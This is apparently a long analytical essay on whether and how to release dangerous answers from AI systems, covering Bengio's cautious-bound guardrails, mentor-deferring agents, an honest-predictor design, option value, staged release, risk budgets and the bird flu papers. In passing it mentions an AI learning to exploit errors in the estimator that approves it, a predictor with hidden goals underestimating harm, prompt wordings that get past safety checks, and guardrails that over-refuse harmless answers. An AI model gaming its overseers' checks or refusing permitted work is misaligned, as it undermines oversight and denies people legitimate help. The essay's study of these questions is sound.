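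Under the cutoff rule, the result depends on α. At α = 0.04, all four theories stay and the bound is 0.30. At 0.1, D drops out and the bound is 0.05. At 0.2, only A and B are left, the bound is 0.002, and the operators release an answer that they would have withheld under the plain average.

An α of 0.2 is too large for the guarantee to mean much. Even if the true theory had a prior weight of 0.5, δ would have to be above 0.4, so confidence in the bound would be below 60 percent. For 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.005 if the true theory's prior weight is 0.1, and below 5 in 100 million if it is one in a million. With an α that small, the set may include almost any theory anyone can think up. The operators cannot check whether their α is small enough, because they don't know which theory is true and so don't know its prior weight.

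The cutoff rule also depends on how people divide up the theories, just as other rules depended on how they divided up the states. Suppose theory C is split into two versions, each with a weight of 0.05 and the same probability of harm. At α = 0.1 neither version meets the cutoff, so the bound drops from 0.05 to 0.002. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because splitting the true theory halves its prior weight, which requires a smaller α. But an operator who had already fixed α would now release the answer. A simple protection is to reject an answer if *either* the average or the bound exceeds the limit.

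### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The player knows ten yes-or-no features of each arm. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The player gives the theories equal weight at first, updates the weights after every pull and tends to choose arms that it expects to pay well.

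If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the best arm's average payout, so the arms that pay the most are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues wanted to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

The experiment tested each of four guardrails in 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold. One used the product rule, one the cutoff rule and one the weighted average. The fourth used the true theory, which would not be available in practice.

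With a low α, the cutoff rule blocked nearly every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. The product rule was about as restrictive. With α close to 1, the cutoff rule blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 percent, because a 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

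Only small, restrictive values of α come with a strong guarantee. Each theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,024, so 95 percent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. With larger values, the bound was in practice at least as high as the true chance of harm far more often than guaranteed, but mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true 50 percent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Evaluators should therefore check such a guardrail's record on the most dangerous cases separately.

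The experiment was also an easy case, because the true theory was always on the list, the computer could calculate every weight exactly, and everybody knew what counted as an explosion.

### Overcaution and the meaning of harm

The first of the six open problems the paper lists is overcaution. The guarantee limits how far the bound can fall below the true risk, but nothing limits how far the bound can rise above the true risk. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is harmful.

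Another problem is that the mathematics requires harm to be defined in advance, as an event that either happens or doesn't. Labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, so Bengio and colleagues would like a machine to interpret a definition written in ordinary language and assign probabilities to its possible meanings. A guardrail that considers every plausible meaning could then block an answer because of the most alarming one, which would make the overcaution worse.

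The other four problems are practical. Somebody has to estimate weights over an enormous set of theories, search that set quickly for the cautious one, and use partial theories, since a full explanation of all the evidence would be too large to compute with. They also have to allow for errors in the neural network that does the estimating, because an AI trained to get its proposals approved might learn to exploit those errors.

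Bengio is hopeful that more computing power will help, because it brings the estimated weights closer to the correct ones without more data. This would reduce calculation errors, but even a perfectly calculated posterior depends on the data and the prior. Dominitz and Manski's point that computing power cannot replace missing information applies here too.

Much of the information an answerer lacks is about harm itself. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether they predict when harm happens or when somebody records it. No data can distinguish the theories while the records are accurate, but if harm goes unrecorded, the evidence favors the theory about records. A sufficiently small α keeps both theories in the set until the first recording failure, but an answerer's records may be incomplete from the start.

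### An agent that asks for help

One suggested remedy for overcaution is to let the agent defer to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

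Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result, which they summarize as "pessimists respect precedent". If an event from a very broad class has never happened and β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody has told the agent that the event is bad or been able to describe it.

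The proof uses an imaginary model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Both models predict the same observations before the event, so the imaginary model's weight relative to the true one doesn't change during that time. While the imaginary model stays in the agent's set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks a different plan or asks the mentor.

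The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the imaginary model's prior weight. If that weight is 1 in 100,000, keeping this bound at or below 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. A long period under the mentor's control beforehand could lower the required β, because it would raise the true model's weight and the imaginary model's with it.

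Choosing models by their share of total belief also fixes the weakness in the cutoff rule. The models the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the average chance of harm can exceed the worst case in the set by at most 1 − β. Splitting a dangerous theory into many small versions wouldn't hide it.

However, the safety result covers unprecedented events whether they are terrible or welcome, such as the first vaccine against a family of viruses. An answerer built this way would therefore tend to refer its most original discoveries to a person. This seems sensible, but the person then has to recognize the danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might still fail to recognize the steps leading to one. They also offer no practical algorithm, except for very simple sets of models.

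### When the true theory is not on the list

Both guarantees assume that the true theory is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 75 percent of the time and that it lands tails 75 percent of the time. The odds in favor of the first theory are 3 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of ten heads is unremarkable after a few hundred tosses, and it makes the odds about 59,000 to 1. The odds will later swing just as far toward the second theory, and they never settle. A guardrail using these two theories would often assign a probability close to 1 to a false theory.

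*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of decision making from AI safety research, addresses this by allowing incomplete hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis can be that an arm pays out between 30 and 70 percent of the time, with the rest left open. This partial description can be true even if nobody could write down the whole truth. The agent maximizes its lowest expected value over everything the hypothesis allows, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does over a set of probability distributions.

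In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind and tested it on two-armed slot machines. In one test, one arm paid out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Ordinary Bayesian agents started with a probability of being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not have one.

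| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 99 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 4 percent | 9.6 |
| 99 percent | Bayesian, assuming 99 percent | 4 percent | 9.6 |
| 99 percent | Bayesian, assuming 1 percent | 65 percent | 609.6 |
| 1 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 0 percent | 39.6 |
| 1 percent | Bayesian, assuming 1 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected value. The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a correctly informed Bayesian and far better than a badly misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, however, its caution led it to give up the better arm nearly all the time. The medians don't reflect the rare catastrophes, but even if each affected run involved a loss of 1,000 points, the Bayesian agent would have lost about 15 points per run on average, less than the 40 that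 the infra-Bayesian agent gave up through caution.

The test shows the value of not relying on a bad prior, but it is weaker evidence about unforeseen dangers, because the trap was among the possibilities the agent had been given. The program also works only for small sets of hypotheses and for repeated choices that don't change the situation.

### Whether to trust the machine that calculates the bound

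A guardrail is only useful if the machine behind it reports its estimates honestly. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on this with a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The training data separate established facts from records that somebody made a claim, so the predictor treats the goals people express as evidence to explain rather than as goals to copy. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people read it.

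The paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is the share of predictors that are dangerous before training, taken at the level of accuracy where that share is largest. The second is the most that training could multiply this share. The paper argues that both factors are small but does not measure them.

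Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares the probability of harm, p, if it releases the answer and if it gives none. It measures the difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. A separate limit applies to the risk from the whole deployment.

Comparing an answer with withholding it is an improvement because it leaves out dangers that would exist anyway, as Nordhaus recommended. But log-odds reflect proportional changes in risk more than absolute ones. If the limit is 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It permits an answer that raises the chance from 40 to 50 percent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41. Operators who care about the number of people harmed would also want a limit on the absolute increase.

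The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and acknowledges that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. The race state in the worked case is one of these.

LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument addresses the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people or isolated honest mistakes, which are the main dangers when a truthful system gives someone a correct but dangerous answer. The guardrail could still estimate the chance that a reader will misuse an answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this estimate will be accurate.

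Other researchers have suggested additions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes replacing the single estimate of harm with a set of estimates and using the highest to decide whether to release, abstain or defer. An operator could, for example, release an answer when the whole range is below the limit, withhold it when the whole range is above, and refer the decision to a person when the limit falls within the range. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one layer of a larger system with independent checks and operational controls, which could still prevent harm if the estimate is wrong.

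### Catastrophes that leave no data

A bound based on evidence can help even with a catastrophe that has never happened, as Cohen and Hutter's imaginary model shows. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about everything before an answer's release and differ only in whether the release leads to disaster. Ten million harmless answers to other questions leave the odds between the theories unchanged. An operator who counted incidents would estimate a risk close to zero, whereas a guardrail with a small enough α would still take into account the theory that predicts disaster.

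But nothing refutes the far-fetched warnings either. Only their prior weights distinguish them from the realistic ones, so people still have to judge which dangers are realistic before the calculation starts. A danger that no theory describes has no effect on the bound, which is the problem of the residual state again.

Evidence can help indirectly, because a theory about a catastrophe usually also makes other predictions. Suppose theory D in the earlier table gives a high chance of harm because it assumes that attackers mainly lack information, and so predicts that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. Suppose the other three theories predict no effect. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group did no better on the core tasks. This result is about 40 times less likely under a fivefold improvement than under no improvement, even if we choose the underlying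 success rate that best suits each prediction.

That would cut D's weight from 0.05 to just over 0.001, and the average chance of harm from 0.021 to about 0.007, which is below the operators' limit. A trial with the more accurate models of late 2026 might raise the weight again. Experiments that measure the steps towards a catastrophe can therefore tighten the bound before any catastrophe happens. This is much harder when the answer is a new discovery, because researchers would have to share it with the trial's participants.

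The confidence level limits how useful the guarantee is for rare disasters. In the worked case, expected value favored full release only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 1 in 300. Suppose the calculated bound is 1 in 300, with 95 percent confidence. In the other 5 percent of cases the true chance could be anything, so the guarantee by itself limits the overall chance only to about 5.3 percent. Ord and colleagues proposed this correction for mistaken arguments. To support a limit of 1 in 300, δ must be well below 1 in 300, which requires an even smaller α and makes the guardrail more restrictive.

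### Severity and benefit

A limit on the probability of harm treats a stolen password and a pandemic alike if both count as harm. In the worked case, suppose the operators define harm as any serious attack, and the chance of the catastrophe state is 2 percent and that of the race state is 8 percent. Withholding the answer leads to an attack only in the race state, so its chance of harm is 8 percent. Full release leads to harm only in the catastrophe state, so its chance is 2 percent. A guardrail that compares the two chances would allow full release, although its expected value is −107 and that of withholding is −24. Full release has the lower expected value because the disaster it risks is much worse than the attack it prevents.

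Operators could set a separate limit for each size of harm. For example, they might allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a hundred people but only a 1 in a billion chance of killing a hundred million, because the expected number of deaths is 0.1 in both cases. The second limit is far stricter than any of these methods could support with useful confidence.

This kind of guardrail also does not account for an answer's benefits. At a limit of 1 percent, it passes a trivial answer with a 0.9 percent chance of harm and blocks a cure with a 1.1 percent chance. It therefore works better as a source of probabilities for another decision rule than as the rule itself. If the bound on the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, as it was at α = 0.1, and the harmless state has a probability of 0.9, full release has an expected value of −408, withholding −15 and limited release about 40. Blocking full release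 is clearly right, but an operator who then withholds the answer without considering limited release gives up about 55 points.

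## What changes when answers can be delayed, restricted or repeated?

The worked case describes one choice about one answer at one moment. In practice, operators can also delay an answer or give it to some people before others. They answer many other questions, and someone else may have the same answer.

### The value of waiting

An operator can release a withheld answer later but cannot take back one already released. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open *option value*. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year.

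Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a piece of wild land. A planner who develops the land now has settled its future. A planner who preserves it can choose again later, after learning more about what each use is worth. For a dangerous answer, let R and W be the values of releasing and withholding it next year. Then

option value = E[max(R, W)] − max(E[R], E[W])

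where E stands for expected value. The first term is the average result if the operator learns the truth and then picks the better option. The second is the best average result if the operator has to pick without learning anything. The first can never be smaller than the second, and this holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose an operator with no rivals has an answer that is worth 100 if it is harmless and −10,000 if it is catastrophic, with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 49.5. If waiting a year reduces the benefit by a tenth but reveals whether the answer is harmless, the operator can release it only if it is, and waiting has an expected value of 89.6. If the operator waited, learned nothing and released the answer anyway, the expected value would be 39.6. Learning before deciding therefore adds 50, which is the option value,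 and the delay subtracts about 10.

Waiting still beats immediate release even if the check catches just over a fifth of the catastrophes, and it is worth 64.6 if the check catches half. But a check that catches half isn't worth waiting a year for if it also blocks more than about 17 percent of harmless answers.

With these payoffs, even a perfect check is worth a year's delay only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 1,000.

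At a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, releasing the answer now has an expected value of −102, so an operator who had to make a final decision now would withhold it, which has a value of 0. A perfect check before release would raise the expected value to about 88. A check that catches only half the catastrophes would add nothing, because about 1 percent of the answers that passed would still be catastrophic. That is just above the break-even probability, so the operator would withhold the answer whatever the result.

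### When waiting loses

The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn more. If nobody studies the danger during the year, the operator loses a tenth of the benefit and then faces the same decision.

What an operator learns may also depend on whether it releases the answer. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits an operator waiting for the result of a laboratory trial. But some facts about misuse emerge only once people have the answer, and in those cases the operator could learn more by giving it to a few trusted testers than by withholding it for a year.

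Another danger of waiting is that somebody else finds the answer first. Suppose this would lose 300 points, as in the race state of the worked case, and can happen only if the answer is not catastrophic. With a perfect check, waiting is better than immediate release only if a rival's chance of succeeding within the year is below about 10 percent. If the check catches only half the catastrophes, that limit falls to about 4 percent.

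People may also die because of the delay. Waiting might plausibly lose a tenth of the benefit of a better battery, but a vaccine design might lose most of its value if it arrives a year into an epidemic. In the example, even a perfect check isn't worth waiting for if the delay loses more than half the benefit. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The death of a patient during the wait is as irreversible as the death of someone killed by a leaked weapon. But the operator can still release the answer to help later patients, whereas a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

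Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new, as long as the world becomes safer in the meantime, according to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*. For example, an operator might withhold details of a software weakness until engineers have fixed it, even though nobody expects to learn more about the weakness. Delay can also miss a brief opportunity, according to the same post.

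### Does expecting to learn justify caution now?

Option value applies most directly to a yes-or-no decision about one answer. Operators also have to decide how freely to answer a class of questions while research into the danger continues. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a similar problem with a product that may turn out to be toxic.

Gollier and colleagues model people's consumption of the product over two periods. The damage depends on how much has built up, and its severity is unknown at first. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects to learn more about it before the second period, and ask which should consume less now.

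Better information will let people adjust their later consumption, which makes them better off on average and so gives them less reason to save. But it will also make their later exposure depend on what they learn, and this added uncertainty about the future gives them a reason to be careful today.

The balance depends on people's absolute risk aversion, A, and on their *prudence*, P, which measures how strongly a more uncertain future makes them save. Expecting to learn justifies more caution now only if P is greater than 2A. In a standard model with constant relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c. The condition is then that γ is less than 1.

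Economists commonly use values of γ from 2 to 5. At those values, expecting to learn would by itself be a reason to consume *more* now. At γ = 1, expecting to learn makes no difference.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. Gollier and colleagues add a rule that people cannot remove what has built up, except by waiting for it to decay. In their example with γ = 0.5, better information cuts present consumption from 10 to 4 without this rule and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the effects of irreversibility and better information conflict, so better information can either raise or lower consumption.

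Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of these other effects. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility justifies caution in more cases than economists generally recognize.

A source that answers questions is only loosely like a toxic product, but the comparison is useful when the answers add up, as the steps of a laboratory method do. Expecting to know more next year is a good reason to hold back one answer that could cause ruin, but a much weaker reason to restrict a whole field, especially if later restrictions could still prevent most of the harm.

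### Releasing in stages

Operators have options between silence and full release. They can give the answer to defenders first, remove the most dangerous details, and set a date for reconsidering what they withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes similar graduated options for AI safety research, which can also contain dangerous material.

| Level | What researchers would release | Equivalent for an answerer |
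|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data and results | The full answer |
| Public with redactions | The same, without details that would help an attacker | A repair, without the method of attack |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders | The full answer, to defenders |
| Delayed release | The reasons for the restriction now, the material later | A notice now, the answer after a review |

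Navaie also proposes that a committee of at least three people decide, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the work and an outside expert in the field. To restrict something, they would have to record who could misuse it and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether milder measures would work, which level they chose and when they would review the decision. Any omission would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could appeal to a committee in which at least half the members were new.

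The review date matters most for option value, because a delay without one easily becomes permanent withholding. Setting a date also requires the committee to say what it expects to learn.

The public log is harder to adapt. Navaie argues that people can disclose that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, without defeating its purpose. That is true of a list of prompts that trick a chatbot. But if an answerer has discovered that a widely trusted cipher can be broken, a log entry naming the cipher gives away the most important fact. The operators could list only a very broad category, such as "computer security", or wait to publish the entry until the flaw is fixed.

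*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal for papers at a leading AI conference. A confidential panel would examine evidence too sensitive to publish, and could order wider disclosure if the secrecy wasn't justified. Researchers who could not show their evidence even to the panel could still mention their claim, but could not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The same standard would suit an operator who wants to release an answer and says the proof of its safety is secret.

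Some would let a government decide whether results can be published. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring high-risk organizations to submit their results to an outside authority before publication. It cites the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security.

A committee can review a few discoveries a month, but not millions of everyday questions. For research done by AI, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests access through monitored online services that verify users' identities, keep detailed records and cut off anyone who shows dangerous intent. Tomašev and colleagues also report the objection that restricting access concentrates power, and that wider access may help people find countermeasures faster.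 They think openness may still be too dangerous in some fields, such as biology, where attack may be easier than defense.

AI companies already restrict whole models in this way. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that, starting in April 2026, about 150 organizations received a preview of Mythos, a model skilled at finding software weaknesses. In June, Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to everyone but kept Mythos restricted. Days later, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had suspended all access to Fable 5 and the newest version of Mythos to comply with a government order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency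 lost access.

A company can therefore withdraw access to a model, which stops new answers but doesn't erase the ones people already have. The episode also shows that governments may decide who counts as a trusted defender, and that a defender's nationality may matter as much as its skill. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026 raised the same question about individual answers.

### How leaks weaken limited release

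The worked case assumes that a leak from the vetted group comes late and does limited damage. Suppose instead that in the catastrophe state any leak has the same effect as full release. If the harmless state has a probability of 90 percent and catastrophe 0.5 percent, limited release is worth 61.6 minus 50 times the chance of a leak, and full release is worth 43.8. Limited release is therefore better only if the chance of a leak is below about 36 percent. Above that, the benefit of the defenders' head start no longer outweighs the loss to people who go without the answer.

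Eight groups that each have a 5 percent chance of leaking would stay under this limit, and so would 43 groups that each have a 1 percent chance. With 150 organizations, as in the Mythos preview, each one's chance of leaking would have to be below about 0.3 percent. Operators who want to include many defenders therefore need very reliable ones, or have to share less with each one.

The length of the repair also matters, because a leak does little harm once defenders have finished. If the group as a whole has a 5 percent chance of leaking the secret each month, the chance of a leak is 26 percent during a six-month repair and 71 percent during a two-year one. Limited release therefore suits problems that defenders can fix quickly. When they can't, as with a pathogen that has no vaccine in prospect, it mostly just delays the leak.

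### Many small risks

Taleb and colleagues warned that small risks of ruin add up when people take them repeatedly. If each of N answers has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Risk per answer | 1,000 answers | 1 million answers | 1 billion answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | almost 100% |
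| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

An operator who wants to keep the total risk from a million answers to 1 percent can accept a risk of only about one in 100 million per answer.

That total is a *risk budget*, the most risk an operator will accept from everything the system does over a set period. The budget has to specify the period, because a 1 percent risk each year becomes 63 percent over a century. It also has to account for the number of operators, because if ten companies each keep to a 1 percent budget, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is almost 10 percent.

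Operators don't have to divide the risk budget equally. If 999,000 routine answers each carry a risk of one in a billion, together they use only a tenth of a budget of 1 percent. The other thousand answers can then carry a risk of about 1 in 110,000 each. It makes sense to use this remaining risk for the answers that do the most good for the risk they add, such as those that help vaccine developers.

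Nobody can check such small risks by counting. Operators would need about 300 million answers without a catastrophe to show that the average risk is below one in 100 million, by the calculation Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratory infections. Even then, the result would hold only if future questions resembled past ones. Commercial aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight-hours. Navaie cites this target but warns against copying the number, because AI safety lacks aviation's accident statistics, clearly defined failures and stable conditions.

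Adding up the expected values of repeated answers works if people can recover from each catastrophe and carry on. In that case, if each answer has a positive expected value, so do a million answers together. But ruin also destroys the value of everything that would have come later, so the values can't simply be added.

Suppose an answerer has a million more answers to give, each worth 100 points, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 points. Judged alone, the next answer is worth giving if its risk of catastrophe is below about 1 in 100. But if a catastrophe would also prevent all the later answers, the loss would be about 100 million points. The threshold then drops to about 1 in a million, even if the later answers are all safe.

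### Answers that combine and answers that share a flaw

The formula assumes that each answer's risk is independent of the other answers, but dangerous knowledge is often spread across several of them. One answer might explain how to grow a virus, another how to keep it stable in air, and a third where to buy the equipment. A reviewer who looks at each answer separately may approve all three.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of answers. A million answers form about 500 billion pairs. If each pair had a one in a trillion chance of leading to a catastrophe, and these chances were independent, the total chance would be about 39 percent. This overstates the danger for a typical million answers, because the answers in nearly all pairs are unrelated. The estimate is better suited to a long series of questions that someone asks with a purpose.

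A single flaw in a safety check can also affect many answers. Suppose an operator estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100 million per answer, but there is a 2 percent chance that the check fails to recognize a whole type of weapon, which would make the risk 1 in 100,000. The average risk per answer is then about 1 in 5 million. Treating the answers as independent would give a 19 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a million answers. The correct figure is only about 3 percent, because nearly all the expected catastrophes come from the case where the flaw exists. In that case, the operator should expect about ten.

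Treating risks as independent can therefore make the total look too low or too high. Jackson and colleagues note that simple risk models often do this, and that *Bayesian networks* can instead represent how each probability depends on others. In the example, lowering the risk of each ordinary answer can't bring the total below 2 percent. To get below that, the operator has to make the shared flaw less likely, perhaps by adding a second check that works differently, or stop soon enough after the first sign of trouble to prevent further harm.

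There are good reasons to apply a decision rule to a whole policy for answering instead of to each answer in isolation. A policy can take into account what a person has already learned, as well as what they are asking now, and how people will adapt to the policy itself. If a certain wording gets past the safety check, others will copy it, so the operator should consider what would happen if a thousand people tried it.

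Policies have drawbacks. To recognize a dangerous series of questions, operators have to keep records of what people ask, and a patient attacker can still spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' systems. A policy can also be so broad that operators refuse students because of what a few experts might do. But the harm from refusals adds up, as the risks of answering do, and an operator who looks at the policy as a whole can see both.

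### When several people hold the same answer

One careful operator can't keep an answer secret if others have it too. Suppose five laboratories have found the same answer, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

When any one of several people can release something, the most optimistic person decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise even if everyone wants what is best for the world and their errors are as often too cautious as too bold. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be a bidder who overestimated the value of the prize. One of their examples is Thomas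 Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which someone in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The holders can first share their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know who the others are, and discussing the answer may spread it. They may still disagree afterwards.

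A holder can instead adjust their own judgment without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favor of release. Suppose each laboratory would favor release 60 percent of the time if release were beneficial and 10 percent of the time if it were harmful. A laboratory that initially thinks harm and benefit equally likely, then judges release beneficial, should put the chance of harm at about 14 percent. If it learns that four others have studied the same answer and chosen silence, that chance rises to about 81 percent. Silence is evidence only if the others had the answer and considered whether to release it, which is hard to know from outside.

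The third way is for each holder to keep their own opinion but let the group decide, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow an existing law or custom, or take a vote. A holder who can't contact the others can imagine how they would vote. With five laboratories that each have a 10 percent chance of error, a majority vote cuts the chance of a harmful release from 41 percent to 0.9 percent.

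A vote helps this much only if the laboratories make different mistakes. If they all rely on AI models trained on the same data, they may make the same ones. If they always do, the chance of a harmful release is 10 percent with or without a vote.

Voting also suppresses some good answers. If releasing an answer would be beneficial and each of the five laboratories favors release 60 percent of the time, at least one will release it 99 percent of the time when they act alone. A majority vote would approve it only 68 percent of the time. If everyone had to agree, it would be approved only 8 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this as the same curse in reverse, because a single pessimist can then block something that would benefit everybody. A committee should therefore avoid giving each member a veto unless wrongly releasing an answer is much worse than wrongly withholding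 it.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history favors people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought they should stay secret. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

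"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public. It also suggests that past societies were so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Science now rewards people for being first and original, so the curse may do more harm today.

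The last reply is plausible but hard to test, and widening the vote is difficult when the voters can't know what they are voting on. A stronger reason for conformity is that a mistaken decision to withhold can usually be reversed. If five laboratories wrongly withhold a useful method, they can vote again in a year, but they can't recall a weapon design once it has been released. This argument holds only if they do vote again, so any agreement to withhold should include a review date and let the laboratory that lost the vote put its case again.

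## How have people decided what to do with dangerous knowledge?

In December 2011 a committee of US scientists and security experts advised withholding part of two research papers on bird flu experiments. About three months later, most of its members voted to publish the papers. AI companies have since made similar decisions about weaknesses in cryptography and about a model's knowledge of weapons.

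People who decide whether to release dangerous knowledge rarely name a rule, so outsiders can only work out which rules would have led to the same choice. A match is weak evidence of how anyone reasoned. In the worked case, for example, several rules lead to limited release, so someone who tells only the defenders may be following any of them or none.

### The bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed nearly 60 percent of the roughly 570 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for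 Biosecurity whether the journals should publish the papers.

The board couldn't give orders, but it could recommend full publication, publication without the details, a delay, or no publication. Its members didn't know whether the viruses would spread between people or how many they would kill, and they had no figure for the chance that somebody would copy the experiments to do harm.

In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (2012), the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity explained why it had unanimously recommended that journals publish the general conclusions of research on adapted avian flu viruses, but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat it. The board argued that a pandemic of such a virus would be a catastrophe for which the world was unprepared, and that scientists have a primary duty to do no harm. It acknowledged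 that the details could help people prepare for a natural pandemic, but judged that the possible harm was greater. The government promised to find a way to give the details to researchers who needed them.

Nobody managed to build that system. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. US export controls were another obstacle, because they largely exempt openly published research, and details held back from publication might lose that exemption. In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people, mostly flu researchers and public health officials, who concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing parts of them immediately.

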